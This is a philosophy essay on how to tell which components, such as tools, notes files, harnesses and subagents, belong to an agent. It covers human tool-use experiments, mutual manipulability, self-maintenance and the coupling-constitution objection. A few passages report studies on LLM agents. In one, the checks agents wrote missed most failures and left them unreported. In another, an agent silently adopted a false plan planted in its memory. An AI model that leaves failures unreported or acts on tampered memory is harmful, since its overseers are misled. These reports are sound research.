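Dotov and colleagues tested the idea with a herding game. Players used a mouse to move a pointer, and a target on the screen fled from it somewhat unpredictably. They tried to keep the target in the middle of a pen while counting backwards aloud in threes. About halfway through a one-minute trial, the mouse developed a fault that made the pointer jump around its correct position. The researchers had set the fault to make the game difficult but not impossible.

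Six students took part in the first experiment, with six trials each and a fault that lasted three seconds. A motion-tracking system recorded the movement of the hand on the mouse. From the sideways acceleration, the researchers estimated how far each fluctuation depended on earlier ones, using a method called detrended fluctuation analysis. They turned the series into a running total, cut it into blocks of n measurements, and fitted a straight line to each block. The typical distance of the points from these lines, F(n), shows how much the series fluctuates over a stretch of that length. Repeating this for blocks of different lengths gives a relation of the form

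F(n) ∝ n^α

If α is 0.5, the series is white noise, and each value is independent of the ones before it. If α is higher, fluctuations tend to persist. An α of 1 indicates 1/f noise, or pink noise, in which short and long stretches of the series look alike.

Before the fault, the exponent was significantly above 0.5. It fell significantly while the mouse malfunctioned, then returned to its earlier level. The researchers had hoped it would fall all the way to 0.5, the value for white noise, but it stayed slightly above that during the fault. They point out that an unready-to-hand tool is still in use, so some of the pattern should remain. Their method could also have blurred the change, because they calculated the exponent over five-second blocks, and every block that covered the three-second fault also included at least two seconds of normal movement.

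The second experiment tested whether the fault drew attention away from the counting. The fault now lasted six seconds, and the researchers analysed data from nine of the thirteen participants. These nine counted significantly more slowly during the fault and returned to their earlier speed afterwards. Two of the people left out had stopped counting when the fault began and never started again, so excluding them made the fault look less disruptive and the recovery more complete.

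The counting may also have slowed because the game suddenly became harder, which takes up more attention whatever the cause. Dotov and colleagues mention that other explanations are possible, but they had no condition in which the target became more erratic while the mouse kept working, so we can't tell from the results whether the extra attention went to the tool or to the game.

Dotov, Nie and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive and movement measures reflect the transition to presence-at-hand*, used a stronger fault and found that players steered worse and remembered more details irrelevant to the task. A second experiment replicated both results. A harder game would normally leave less attention for irrelevant details, so the better memory suggests that the players' attention had moved away from the goal of the game, although not necessarily to the mouse.

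### The dispute over 1/f noise

The movement results bear on whether the mouse is part of the agent only if the exponent indicates whether person and mouse form a single system. Dotov and colleagues took 1/f noise as a sign of an interaction-dominant system, in which the parts continually change one another's behaviour over many timescales. In a component-dominant system, by contrast, separate parts with fixed roles pass signals to each other. If the hand and the mouse form one interaction-dominant system, 1/f noise should appear where they meet and weaken when the mouse fails.

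The best evidence for this reading of 1/f noise came from a study of key presses. In *The Emergent Coordination of Cognitive Function* (2007), Kello, Beltz and colleagues recorded how quickly people pressed a key and how long they held it down, over long series of presses. Both measures showed 1/f noise, but they were uncorrelated, and the researchers could disturb one without the other. If a single slow process, such as drifting attention, had caused the noise, the two should have risen and fallen together. Kello and colleagues concluded that 1/f noise comes from how all the parts of the brain and body coordinate.

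Their critics reply that several independent processes, some fast and some slow, can together produce the same pattern. Nie, Dotov and Chemero (2011), in *Readiness-to-hand, extended cognition, and multifractality*, accepted that component-dominant systems can produce 1/f-like noise and reanalysed the first mouse experiment with another measure. An analysis with a single exponent assumes that small and large fluctuations grow with time in the same way. A multifractal analysis estimates separate exponents for small and large fluctuations and measures the spread between them. Nie and colleagues regard a wide spread as stronger evidence of interaction.

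The average spread was 0.236 before the fault, 0.202 during it and 0.199 afterwards. Nie and colleagues had predicted the fall but not the lack of recovery. If the spread measures how far the mouse is part of the system, the mouse was no more a part of it after the fault than during it. They suggest that the fault had tired the players. They found no significant change from one trial to the next, but this doesn't rule out a decline within each minute of play, which could have narrowed the spread even with a mouse that never failed.

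In *Empirical Evidence for Extended Cognitive Systems*, Favela, Amon and colleagues (2021) looked for similar patterns with other tools. Blindfolded students judged whether they could walk through a doorway between 40 and 75 centimetres wide. They explored it with either a wooden rod or the Enactive Torch, a handheld device that measures distance and makes a wristband vibrate more strongly when a surface is near. Data from 19 of the 27 students were usable. The average exponent of their hand movements was 1.29 with the rod and 1.27 with the torch, between the values for pink noise and a random walk (1.5). Favela and colleagues conclude that person and tool formed an extended cognitive system.

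This evidence is weaker than that from the mouse experiments. Favela and colleagues never disturbed the tools or recorded hand movements without a tool, so they couldn't show that the pattern depended on the tool. Heartbeats also show 1/f noise, so finding it in a hand that holds a rod may reveal something only about the hand. The researchers acknowledge that their data also fit a theory in which the brain does all the thinking and merely represents the tool. They also warn that both wider and narrower multifractal spreads can accompany poor health or performance, which makes it harder to interpret the narrower spread in the mouse experiment as a loss of integration. Chemero is an author of all four tool studies.

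Hasselman (2013), in *When the blind curve is finite*, argues that no estimate of this kind can identify the process behind a series, because many different models produce the same curve. He thinks that existing experiments favour interaction-dominant explanations, but he wants rival theories to be judged on how accurately they predict results in advance. The mouse experiments partly meet this standard, since Dotov and colleagues predicted that the exponent would fall. But a theory in which the mouse is always a separate object also predicts a fall, because the fault moved the pointer by random amounts, and a player who corrects for random jumps will make more random hand movements. To tell the two theories apart, an experimenter could make the target jump at random while the mouse works normally. If the exponent fell just as far, the fall in the original experiment would not be evidence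 that the mouse had left the system.

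## The case for influence in both directions

Some philosophers hold that a component is part of an agent only if influence runs both ways, so that changing the component changes what the agent does, and vice versa. A hand moves a computer mouse, for example, and the pointer's response changes what the hand does next. A power supply, by contrast, keeps an agent running, but the agent does very little to it. This view doesn't refer to belief, trust or attention, so, like the dependence view, it needs no theory of what thinking is.

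The idea comes from the philosopher Carl Craver's book on neuroscience, *Explaining the Brain* (2007), which set out to explain how scientists tell which parts of an animal belong to the mechanism behind a particular ability. Suppose a mouse is swimming in a tank of cloudy water, looking for a hidden platform. Its hippocampus, a brain region, maps the tank while its stomach digests a meal. Both processes happen inside the mouse, but only the mapping helps to explain how it finds the platform.

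### Craver's three conditions

Craver's account is known as mutual manipulability. In the version that Krickel (2020) gives in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, ψ stands for the activity of the whole, such as finding the platform, and φ for the activity of a possible component, such as producing the maps. Then φ is a component of ψ if

1. φ is a part of ψ, in the sense that it happens within the space and time that ψ takes up;
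2. some intervention on φ changes ψ;
3. some intervention on ψ changes φ.

Condition 2 calls for a bottom-up experiment, such as damaging the hippocampus and seeing whether the mouse still finds the platform. Condition 3 calls for a top-down experiment, such as making the mouse swim and recording from its hippocampus. Both experiments require what the philosopher James Woodward calls an ideal intervention. An ideal intervention on φ affects ψ only through φ. If a drug suppressed the hippocampus but also weakened the mouse's legs, a slow swim would be weak evidence about the maps.

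The bottom-up condition is causal dependence again, so this view adds the top-down condition and the requirement of parthood. People disagree about what a mixed result means. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021) say in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* that passing both experiments is enough to show that something is a component, and failing both is enough to show that it isn't, but passing only one leaves the matter open. Many critics read Craver as saying that a component has to pass both.

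### Copying coloured blocks

In 2012 the philosopher David Kaplan proposed using Craver's account to find the boundaries of cognition. He started from activities that everyone agrees involve cognition, rather than from a definition of it, and asked what constitutes them. His best-known example is an experiment that Ballard and colleagues published in 1995. Gillett, Whyte and colleagues, including Kaplan himself, describe it in detail in *Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion* (2022).

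Participants copied a pattern of coloured blocks shown on a computer screen, using a mouse to drag blocks from a supply into a workspace while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They often looked at the pattern twice for each block, once before picking it up and again before putting it down. They seem to have remembered only the block's colour after the first look and only its position after the second, rather than memorising both in a single glance. They looked twice most often at the start, when many blocks remained.

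In a control condition, participants had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen. They still finished the task but took about three times as long, even though they could easily see the model from there.

Kaplan takes these results to satisfy both experimental conditions. Giving people the copying task changed their eye movements, and preventing the eye movements changed the copying. The eye movements are therefore components of a memory task, although they happen outside the brain. Gravity is not a component, because a change in gravity could affect how well someone copies the blocks, but copying them doesn't change gravity. The same reasoning excludes the things we perceive, since changing a vase changes what a person sees, but interfering with the person's vision doesn't change the vase.

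Gillett and colleagues also discuss an example that, unlike eyes, lies outside the body. Some fish draw energy from vortices, which are whirls in the surrounding water. In top-down experiments, researchers set fish swimming and filmed their wakes. Black surfperch shed rings of water that pushed them forward, while bluegill sunfish shed mostly sideways rings that gave little thrust. In a bottom-up experiment, researchers added vortices to the water, and the fish used their muscles less while still swimming steadily. Gillett and colleagues conclude that water outside the fish can be a component of the mechanism that propels it.

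### Fat-handed interventions

Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016) set out a logical problem with the top-down condition in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*. One of their examples is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Potassium ions leave certain cells, the pressure in the cells drops, and the tissue collapses. These events make up the folding, so the folding cannot change unless at least one of them changes. Anything that causes the plant to fold must therefore also act on the ions, the pressure or the tissue.

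An ideal intervention I on the whole would affect the component only by way of the whole, as in the first line below. The second line shows what actually happens:

I → ψ → φ

ψ ← I → φ

A whole doesn't cause its own parts to change, so an intervention on the whole can change a part only by also acting on that part directly. Philosophers call such an intervention fat-handed, because it changes more than its target. If Craver's account requires ideal interventions, which change only their target, then nothing can satisfy the top-down condition. Baumgartner and Wilutzky (2017), in *Is it possible to experimentally determine the extension of cognition?*, point out that this would exclude neurons as well as notebooks from being parts of an agent.

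Woodward later relaxed his definition to permit fat-handed interventions where one thing depends on another without being caused by it. But such an intervention changes the whole and the component together even if neither is part of the other, so seeing both change is no longer evidence of parthood. Baumgartner and Gebharter therefore allow only an inference to the best explanation. If researchers change the whole in many different ways and some component also changes every time, constitution would explain why the two always change together.

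Baumgartner and Wilutzky add that there is always a rival explanation, in which the whole and its components are separate things that happen to share all their causes. The constitutive explanation makes the bolder prediction that no future experiment will separate the whole from its components, but the rival is simpler because it contains fewer relations. They think choosing between the two is a practical decision about which virtues matter in a theory. Experiments can still rule out a component by showing that it and the whole can change independently.

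Krickel's answer is to divide the activity into phases, an idea from her earlier paper *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance* (2018). Copying a pattern takes time. An experimenter who changes the pattern early on will see different eye movements a moment later, and one who then fixes the participant's gaze will see slower copying after that. With ψ₁ for an earlier phase and ψ₂ for a later one, the test looks for

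ψ₁ → φ → ψ₂

Each arrow is an ordinary causal relation between separate events, so ideal interventions are possible. The bridge agent fits this pattern well. Reading a web page causes the agent to write a date in its notes file, and that date later causes an entry in the table.

Kirchhoff (2017), in *From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension*, also interprets the account as being about influence over time, but he draws the stronger conclusion that causes can be constituents when things continuously act on one another. Krickel keeps causation and constitution separate. In her version, the two experiments establish only causal relations, and the claim that φ is a component and not just a cause depends on the requirement that φ be part of the activity.

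### The parthood problem

Kaplan left this requirement out when he applied the account to cognition. Krickel shows why it is needed with the example of tiredness and sleep. Tiredness makes people sleep, and sleep makes them less tired, so each changes when the other does, yet neither is a component of the other. Gillett and colleagues now accept that Kaplan should have kept the requirement.

Baumgartner and Wilutzky object that keeping it makes the test circular. People who think cognition happens only in the brain deny that eye movements are part of any cognitive process, so a test based on the assumption that they are cannot settle the dispute.

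Krickel replies that parthood in this sense is a very weak claim, meaning only that one thing happens where and when the other does. The mouse's digestion meets that standard without helping the mouse find the platform. Anyone who denies that eye movements are part of the copying would have to say either that the copying stops whenever the eyes move or that it happens somewhere else. The first is implausible because the brain is working on the task throughout. The second seems to require assuming that cognition happens only in the brain, which would also make the argument circular.

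This reply is convincing for copying blocks, which plainly includes looking at them, but less convincing for a notes file. Reading and writing the file are parts of compiling a table of bridges, but a defender of a narrow boundary can say that deciding what to write next happens only in the base model and that the file supplies some of its input. Smart (2022), in *Toward a Mechanistic Account of Extended Cognition*, describes the same difficulty with long multiplication. Pen and paper are components of multiplying on paper, but not of the process in a person's head that produces each pen stroke. Both processes exist, and we can't determine by experiment which one to ask about.

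### Arms, hearts and gestures

Krickel's own objection is that the account counts too many things as components, even when everyone agrees on the activity. Participants move their arms while copying the pattern. Holding their arms still would stop the copying, and giving them a different pattern would change how their arms move. By Craver's conditions, then, arm movements are components of a memory task, and legs would similarly be components of Otto's walk to the museum. Nobody thinks this shows that cognition extends beyond the brain, since any behaviour needs a body to carry it out. Krickel calls this the challenge of trivial extendedness.

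Craver noticed that someone whose heart stops can no longer complete words from their first few letters, and that a sufficiently gruelling word test would change the person's heartbeat. A power supply is similar, because a harder job may draw more electricity. Hewitson, Kaplan and Sutton suggested in 2018 that components also need specific effects. This would exclude the heart, because no change in heartbeat would make someone write one word instead of another. It wouldn't exclude arms, because nudging a participant's arm changes where a particular block lands.

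Krickel therefore adds a requirement that concerns ability more than behaviour. Psychologists used block-copying to study working memory, the ability to recall information shortly after receiving it, which people also use in many other tasks. A component counts as cognitive only if it is *behaviour-unspecific*, meaning that it is at work however researchers present the information and whatever form of answer they ask for. Arm movements fail this requirement because participants could say aloud where each block should go while a computer placed it.

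Eye movements are a harder case. Blindfolded people might be able to copy a pattern by touch, probably without the same eye movements, but Krickel knows of no study that has tried it. She leaves open whether eye movements qualify, while Gillett and colleagues think they probably will. Gesture is her best candidate for a cognitive component outside the brain. People gesture on the telephone, in the dark and when talking to themselves. They gesture more as a problem gets harder, and solve fewer problems when not allowed to gesture. Researchers have seen this in several kinds of spatial task, though not in every possible version.

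The requirement is much easier to fail than to pass. A component is excluded if even one version of the task can be done without it, but researchers would have to test every version to confirm it, and there may be a great many. The requirement applies to parts of the brain too. If people can do the task by touch, a brain region that handles only visual information is no more a cognitive component of working memory than an arm is. Whether something is a component also depends on the ability being tested, so gestures could be components of spatial problem-solving but not of conversation.

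### A search index and a notes file

Suppose the bridge agent now searches an index instead of the live web. The index is a saved collection of web pages that the agent can query but not alter. The agent still keeps its notes file, and the activity is compiling the table.

In the bottom-up experiment, a researcher changes the recorded opening date of an obscure footbridge from 1931 to 1937. The researcher edits the index before the agent searches it in one run, and in another edits the notes file after the agent has saved the date and the original search result has left the context window. If the agent relies on what it reads, the table will give 1937 in both runs.

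In the top-down experiment, the researcher asks the agent for tunnels instead of bridges, then compares each component with its state at the end of the original job. The notes file is now about tunnels. The pages in the index are the same, but the agent has sent different queries and received different results. The table lists the expected results and two further changes that are relevant to Krickel's requirement.

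| Intervention | Read-only index | Notes file |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a date in the component | Agent's answer changes | Agent's answer changes |
| Change the task and compare stored text | No change | Changes |
| Change the task and compare what the component returns | Changes | Changes |
| User supplies all the web pages directly | Agent doesn't need it | Agent still uses it |
| User asks about only three bridges | Agent still uses it | Agent may not need it |

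The notes file passes both of Craver's experiments. The result for the index depends on what we count as the component. If the component is the stored text, the index passes the bottom-up experiment and fails the top-down one. Critics who require passing both would exclude the index, as Kaplan excludes gravity, but on Craver's account the result is inconclusive.

Excluding the index because it stores the same thing when the task changes would also exclude the base model's weights in most current agents. The weights stay the same during a task, and asking for tunnels instead of bridges doesn't alter them. Excluding them would be unwelcome because they shape everything the agent does.

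But Craver's conditions concern activities, and the index's activity is answering queries. That activity changes with the task, so the index passes both experiments. A calculator also passes, because it receives different sums in a different job, as does almost any tool that takes input from the agent. The top-down condition therefore excludes gravity but hardly any of the components whose status people dispute.

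Krickel's requirement distinguishes the index from the notes file only after we choose an ability. For the ability to recall information found earlier in a job, the index is unnecessary when the user supplies the pages, so it has the same status as the participants' arms. But the notes file may also be unnecessary when there are only three bridges and everything fits in the context window. To count the notes file as part of the agent, one could define the ability as recalling more than the context window can hold. That ability is reasonable to study, but defining it this way settles much of what the experiment was supposed to test.

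### The 2021 revision

Craver and colleagues have since changed the account. They now describe an activity as a process that runs from an input to an output, and a component as something that lies causally between the two. They build on "causal inbetweenness" from Harinen's *Mutual manipulability and causal inbetweenness* (2018). In their example, a roundworm backs away when something taps its head. The tap is the input, the backward movement is the output, and the neurons that carry the signal lie between them.

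Three experiments together establish that something is a component. Applied to the notes file, they would go as follows:

- **Inhibition.** The researcher starts the job and blocks the file, and the table comes out differently.
- **Stimulation.** The researcher adds a date to the file for a bridge that the agent has not looked up, and the date appears in the table.
- **Activation.** The researcher starts the job without interfering, and the agent writes to the file on the way to a finished table.

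A matching condition requires the component to behave in the same way, and within overlapping ranges, in all three. Brushing the worm's head makes a certain neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation can kill that neuron, but this doesn't show that brushing kills neurons. For the notes file, the condition favours changing 1931 to 1937 over filling the file with random characters, which the agent would never write. It also raises a doubt about the fish, because the vortices that researchers added to the water may have been quite unlike the ones that fish produce themselves.

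The revised account drops parthood as a separate condition, because whatever lies between the input and the output is automatically part of the process. Craver and colleagues present the experiments as sufficient but not necessary for showing that something is part of a mechanism. A person who loses one kidney may show no change in the balance of their blood, because the other takes over. Removing one of two identical memories may likewise have no effect. A bicycle's bottom bracket, the fixed housing in which the pedal spindle turns, does not change when someone pedals, yet the bicycle won't move without it. Similarly, the stored pages of a read-only index don't change when the task changes, but this is not evidence that they lie outside the mechanism.

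Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, argue that the revision gives up what made the original attractive. Finding out what lies between an input and an output is ordinary causal discovery, so constitution no longer differs from causation as Craver intended. They also argue that the experiments cannot show that anything is outside the boundary, because failing them proves nothing. This second criticism matters more for tests on agents, because the revised experiments could support counting the notes file as a component of compiling the table but could not exclude the index if it failed them.

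### Groups and people using AI

Philosophers have also applied these ideas to systems that include several people or a person and a machine. Baumgartner and Casini cite Smart's argument that a wearable holographic device and its holograms are components of a person's attempt to predict a protein's structure. *Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems* (2026), a conference abstract, proposes a test for people who use language models. Researchers would change the model's memory, context or training and look for changes in the person's reasoning, then change the person's goals or prompts and look for changes in the model. The abstract reports no results. Almost any chatbot would pass the second part, because different prompts produce different replies. The proposal also requires person and model to be closely integrated on eight further dimensions, and researchers would have to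 rely mainly on these to distinguish extended cognition from ordinary chatbot use.

Even when a test shows that a component is part of a larger system, it doesn't settle which agent the component belongs to. The crew and instruments of a large ship work out its position together, and experiments could show that each contributes. Smart argues that the navigation belongs to the ship and not to any one sailor. He also compares a person who uses an AI system to solve a problem with an AI system that uses a person to solve one. If the two arrangements had the same parts and the same flow of information, every intervention would have the same effect in both. Philosophers have suggested deciding ownership by who created the arrangement, who controls it or who is responsible for the outcome, but Smart regards the problem as unsolved.

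The bridge agent and its subagent raise the same problem. Changing the subagent's summary changes what the bridge agent writes, and changing the bridge agent's request changes the summary. This influence in both directions fits equally well with the subagent being part of the bridge agent and with both being parts of a larger agent.

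## The case for self-maintenance

One view, with roots in cybernetics and theoretical biology, holds that an agent's parts are the things it keeps in working order. The body's parts include its skin, for example, because it heals a cut there, but not its coat, which it doesn't mend. On this view, a perturbation test should look for repair. Suppose a researcher scrambles the bridge agent's notes file. If the agent looks up the dates again and finishes its table, it has only compensated for the loss. If it also restores the file, it has treated the file as part of itself. The subagent would likewise belong to whichever agent repairs it when it breaks.

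### The homeostat

In 1948 the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that could recover from interference with its own wiring. *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) describes its four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sent the other three a current proportional to how far its magnet had swung from the centre, and these currents moved the other magnets. Depending on how the units were connected, the magnets either settled in the centre and returned there after a push, or swung further and further until they reached the side.

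When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a switch in its unit stepped to a new position and changed the unit's connections. Each of the four switches had 25 positions, giving 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations, and Ashby took the values for the positions from a table of random numbers. A switch kept stepping until the magnets settled. Ashby called such a system ultrastable. If its connections to the wing flaps were reversed, an ordinary automatic pilot would roll the plane further and further, but an ultrastable one would change its own connections until the plane flew level.

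In one test of the homeostat, Ashby reversed the connection from one unit to another. The magnets swung out of position until a switch stepped to a new setting, which reversed the connection running back from the second unit to the first. This cancelled the effect of Ashby's reversal, and the system became stable again. The connection Ashby had reversed stayed reversed, so the homeostat maintained the position of its magnets by compensating for the change to its wiring, not by repairing it.

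Ashby also joined two magnets with a light glass fibre, so that they could only move together. This made the system unstable, and it stepped through new connections until it reached some that were stable with the fibre in place. Removing the fibre made it unstable again. On the dependence view, the fibre had become part of the homeostat, although the homeostat did nothing to keep it. Ashby wasn't trying to draw such a boundary. He treated an organism and its environment as one system, and when he trained the homeostat by forcing a magnet aside after each wrong response, he counted the trainer as part of the system too.

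Di Paolo (2006) describes a light-seeking robot that worked on the same principle. Its artificial neurons changed their connections whenever their activity became too high or too low. After an experimenter swapped its left and right sensors, the robot became unstable and its connections began to change. It eventually adapted and found its way to lights again with the sensors still swapped.

### Systems that make their own parts

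In the 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed a stricter idea, autopoiesis, or self-making. A system is autopoietic if it is a network of processes that produces the components that keep the network going and separate it from its surroundings. A cell makes enzymes that help build its membrane, and the membrane holds the enzymes together so that they can keep building it. On this view, a component is part of the cell because the cell's processes produce it and it helps keep them going.

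The self-maintenance view counts something as part of a system only if the system both makes it and needs it to keep going. This rules out the background conditions that are a problem for the dependence view, such as sunlight, which a plant cell needs but doesn't make. It also rules out the bridge agent's finished table, which the agent makes but doesn't need to keep going. The notes file comes closer to meeting both conditions, since the agent writes it and later relies on it.

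Applied strictly, though, the idea excludes almost all of the bridge agent, which made neither its base model nor its harness. To cover such agents, it has to be weakened to require upkeep instead of production. A component would then be part of an agent if the agent keeps it working and it helps keep the agent going, whoever made it.

### Measuring what helps a system persist

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, give a way to measure the second half of that condition. They ask how much of the information a system has about its environment helps it to go on existing. Let X₀ and Y₀ be the states of the system and the environment at the start. A viability function V measures how far the system still exists at a later time τ. Their main choice is negative entropy,

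V = Σ p(x_τ) log₂ p(x_τ)

with the sum running over the system's possible states. V is high when the system keeps to a few states, as an organism must, because its atoms have far fewer living arrangements than dead ones. They also discuss a simpler choice, the probability that the system is in a state where it can still maintain itself.

The intervention scrambles the match between system and environment but leaves each of them as it was on average:

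p(x₀, y₀) → p(x₀) p(y₀)

Imagine birds that have hidden food and remember where. Moving each bird to a random forest leaves it with a memory, and leaves the forest with hidden food, but the two no longer correspond. The value of the information is the loss of viability,

ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

The loss is large for the birds, because more of them starve within the year, but close to zero for rocks moved between fields. Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble only part of the information to find out which of it matters. They measure semantic information as the smallest amount of mutual information that can remain after scrambling without changing V.

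One of their models has five places in a row, with food equally likely to be in any of them. An agent starts at place 3, walks towards where it believes the food is, and eats if it comes within one place of it. An agent that knows the location has log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of information and, if we ignore a small chance that the food spoils, always survives. Now scramble its belief. Food at places 2, 3 and 4 is within reach from the start. The agent reaches food at place 1 only if it happens to believe in place 1 or 2, and food at place 5 only if it believes in place 4 or 5. The probability of survival is therefore

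3/5 + 2 × (1/5 × 2/5) = 0.76

Taking V as the probability of survival, the information is worth 1 − 0.76 = 0.24. But the agent doesn't need all of it, because it can eat at once from any of the middle three places. It needs to know only whether the food is at place 1, in the middle or at place 5, which takes

2 × (1/5) log₂ 5 + (3/5) log₂ (5/3) ≈ 1.37 bits

Information can also harm an agent. In a second model, the agent walks away from the food, and its 1.37 bits of information make it more likely to die.

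*Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) presented a later model, which measured a forager's viability by its lifetime. Making the forager's sensor less accurate barely changed its lifetime until accuracy fell below a threshold, after which further losses steadily shortened it. An agent that is barely affected by mild corruption of its information may therefore still need that information.

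The researcher has to draw an agent's boundary before scrambling anything, so the measure doesn't find that boundary by itself. It also identifies what a system needs to know about things outside it, such as the birds' hidden food. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest identifying agents by trying different boundaries and timescales and choosing those with the most semantic information, but they leave this for future work. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) also starts with a fixed division between agent and environment.

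For the bridge agent, the larger obstacle is viability. If a researcher swaps its notes for notes on tunnels, the table gets worse, but the harness still starts the next step and the weights are unharmed. The swap affects the agent's persistence no more than moving a rock to another field affects the rock's. Using the table's quality as V would give a positive value, but it would again measure only causal dependence. *Causal Leverage Density* (Bartlett, 2024) deliberately takes a similar step, keeping the scrambling but measuring any change in a system's future, whether or not it affects survival.

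### A robot that lost part of a leg

In 2006 the engineers Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that had to work out the shape of its own body. It moved, recorded how its body tilted, and generated 15 models that might explain the readings. It then chose the movement for which the models' predictions differed most. After 16 movements it used the best model to plan a way of walking. It inferred the correct arrangement of limbs in 13 of 30 runs, compared with 7 and 8 for two versions that moved at random.

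The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg, and the robot revised its model. The damaged leg was 9.7 centimetres long, and the robot's estimate was off by 2.2 centimetres on average, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 centimetres for the versions that moved at random. The robot used the new model to plan a different gait and moved forward again. Finding this model was easier than finding the first, because the researchers let only the sizes of the limbs vary and started the search from the best model of the earlier runs.

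The robot compensated for its damaged leg without repairing it, but it did repair its self-model, which the damage had made false. On the self-maintenance view, this is evidence that the model is part of the robot. It is weaker evidence about the leg. The researchers suggested that future machines could use the same process to detect a tool they had just picked up. Such a machine would add a hammer to its model of its body as readily as a new leg.

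Agents built on language models now revise software in a similar cycle of trial and correction. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had agents write programs for arcade games and online services, along with checks to run while the programs worked alone. They then changed the environment so that many programs failed. One program for the submarine game Seaquest checked that reaching a diver added one to the number on board. When the researchers made divers swim away, the submarine never reached one, so the check never ran and the failure went unreported.

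Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote checks that missed 52 percent of failures in Seaquest and 89 percent in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. But when the researchers called Codex back without telling it what had changed, it repaired 69 of the 77 Seaquest failures the checks had missed and all 55 in AppWorld. An agent that leaves a component broken may therefore be able to repair it but have failed to detect the fault.

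When an added paragraph of instructions told Codex that only a broken check would call it back, its misses with new programs fell from 69 to 6 percent in Seaquest and from 95 percent to zero in AppWorld. Three open models still missed at least 84 percent in AppWorld. Codex's improvement is a problem for the self-maintenance view, because the paragraph more plausibly changed what the agent took its job to be than which things were parts of it.

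### The carpenter's saw

An agent's upkeep of a thing is neither sufficient nor necessary for that thing to be part of the agent. A carpenter sharpens a saw, oils it and replaces its handle, but the saw is not part of the carpenter. Adults can't regrow lost tooth enamel, but a tooth that a dentist has filled is still part of the patient.

The second point matters for language-model agents because engineers, or software that engineers set up, maintain most harnesses. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) presents a system that traces failed runs to faults in a harness and then changes it. In *Harness^2* (2026), a model edits another agent's harness because its prompt assigns it that job. The repair agent in *SPEAR* (2026), a system for auditing smart contracts, fixes broken test code without waiting for a command, but its designers gave it that role. If upkeep determined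 which agent a harness is part of, the harness would belong to whoever repairs it and not to the agent that runs on it.

An agent may also have good reason not to repair its own notes. *When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) compared ways of handling medical records after someone withdraws or replaces a document. With short records, every method that kept and updated a memory used at least twice as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as rereading the current documents. An agent that abandons a damaged notes file and returns to its sources may just be saving tokens.

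A defender of the view can reply that the carpenter sharpens the saw because a job needs it, whereas skin heals whether or not a job needs it. On this reply, upkeep counts mainly when no current task needs the component. Retries and repairs during a task would count for little, since the task gives the agent a reason to mend any tool it is using.

The reply makes the view more plausible, but the view still fails as a definition. Carpenters also sharpen saws on quiet days for future jobs, and some people polish an heirloom hand plane they will never use. Upkeep of an idle component is at most evidence that an agent treats it differently from other things around it.

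### Upkeep when there is nothing to do

To test for this, a researcher could wait until the bridge agent has delivered its table, tell it that there is no more work, and let it keep running. In one fork the researcher damages the notes file, in a second a similar file that belongs to the user, and in a third neither. The instructions never mention maintenance, and the agent is told that no later job will use either file. If the agent restores its own file much more often than the user's, it behaves as the self-maintenance view predicts. If it restores both equally often, it may just have a general tendency to repair damaged files.

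The agent also needs access to an intact copy of each file. When Zhu and colleagues altered a plan that an agent had just saved to its memory, the agent adopted the false plan without objection and carried it out. It had gathered no evidence yet, so it had nothing to check the plan against. If an agent in the idle test leaves its file damaged, the researcher should ask it afterwards whether the file looks right, to find out whether it missed the damage or chose not to repair it.

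No report from 2025 or 2026 seems to describe a language-model agent restoring its own damaged notes or tools without being asked. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) provides a baseline for such a test. Agents running on six models had a memory store, no task, and permission to do what they wanted for ten cycles. In 18 runs, they took up projects, experiments on themselves or philosophical questions about their own nature. They used their memories heavily, averaging from 16 operations per run with Grok 4 to 38.7 with Claude Opus 4.1, although their instructions had told them that they maintained a database of memories. Szeider damaged nothing, so the runs don't show whether the agents would repair a damaged memory.

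The nightly memory rewrites in *Can an LLM dream?* come closest to unprompted upkeep. In one run with passages of *Moby-Dick* mixed into the day's transcript, the agent kept all of that text out of its memory and added 112 notes marking content as corrupted, although its instructions never mentioned corruption. In a run with plausible false details instead, its memory held only one such note. In both runs, the agent was assigned the rewriting, and the damage was to the transcript rather than the memory.

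## The case that no such test can settle the question

The views so far disagree about which responses matter, but they all assume that some pattern of responses would be evidence that a component is part of the agent. In *The bounds of cognition*, Adams and Aizawa (2001) reject this assumption when the question is whether a tool is part of someone's thinking. In their view, perturbing a notebook can reveal only how it is causally connected to a person's thinking, and no causal connection, however tight, makes the notebook part of that thinking.

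### The strip and the room

Adams and Aizawa's best-known example is a thermostat. It contains a bimetallic strip, made of two metals that expand by different amounts, so the strip bends as it warms and switches on the air conditioner. The air in the room warms the strip, and the strip's bending leads to cooler air. The connection is constant, reliable and runs in both directions, yet the expansion happens only in the strip. Similarly, the kidneys can't filter blood unless the heart pumps it, but the filtering happens only in the kidneys. Adams and Aizawa call the step from "connected to the process" to "part of the process" the coupling-constitution fallacy.

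The room would pass both of Craver's experiments. Opening a window changes how far the strip expands, and warming the strip with a match changes the temperature of the room. Only the parthood requirement rules out the air as a component, and critics dispute that requirement when the process is thinking.

Adams and Aizawa reply to Clark and Chalmers that comparing the loss of a tool to the loss of part of the brain at best assumes the disputed claim that processes outside the head are of the same kind as those inside.

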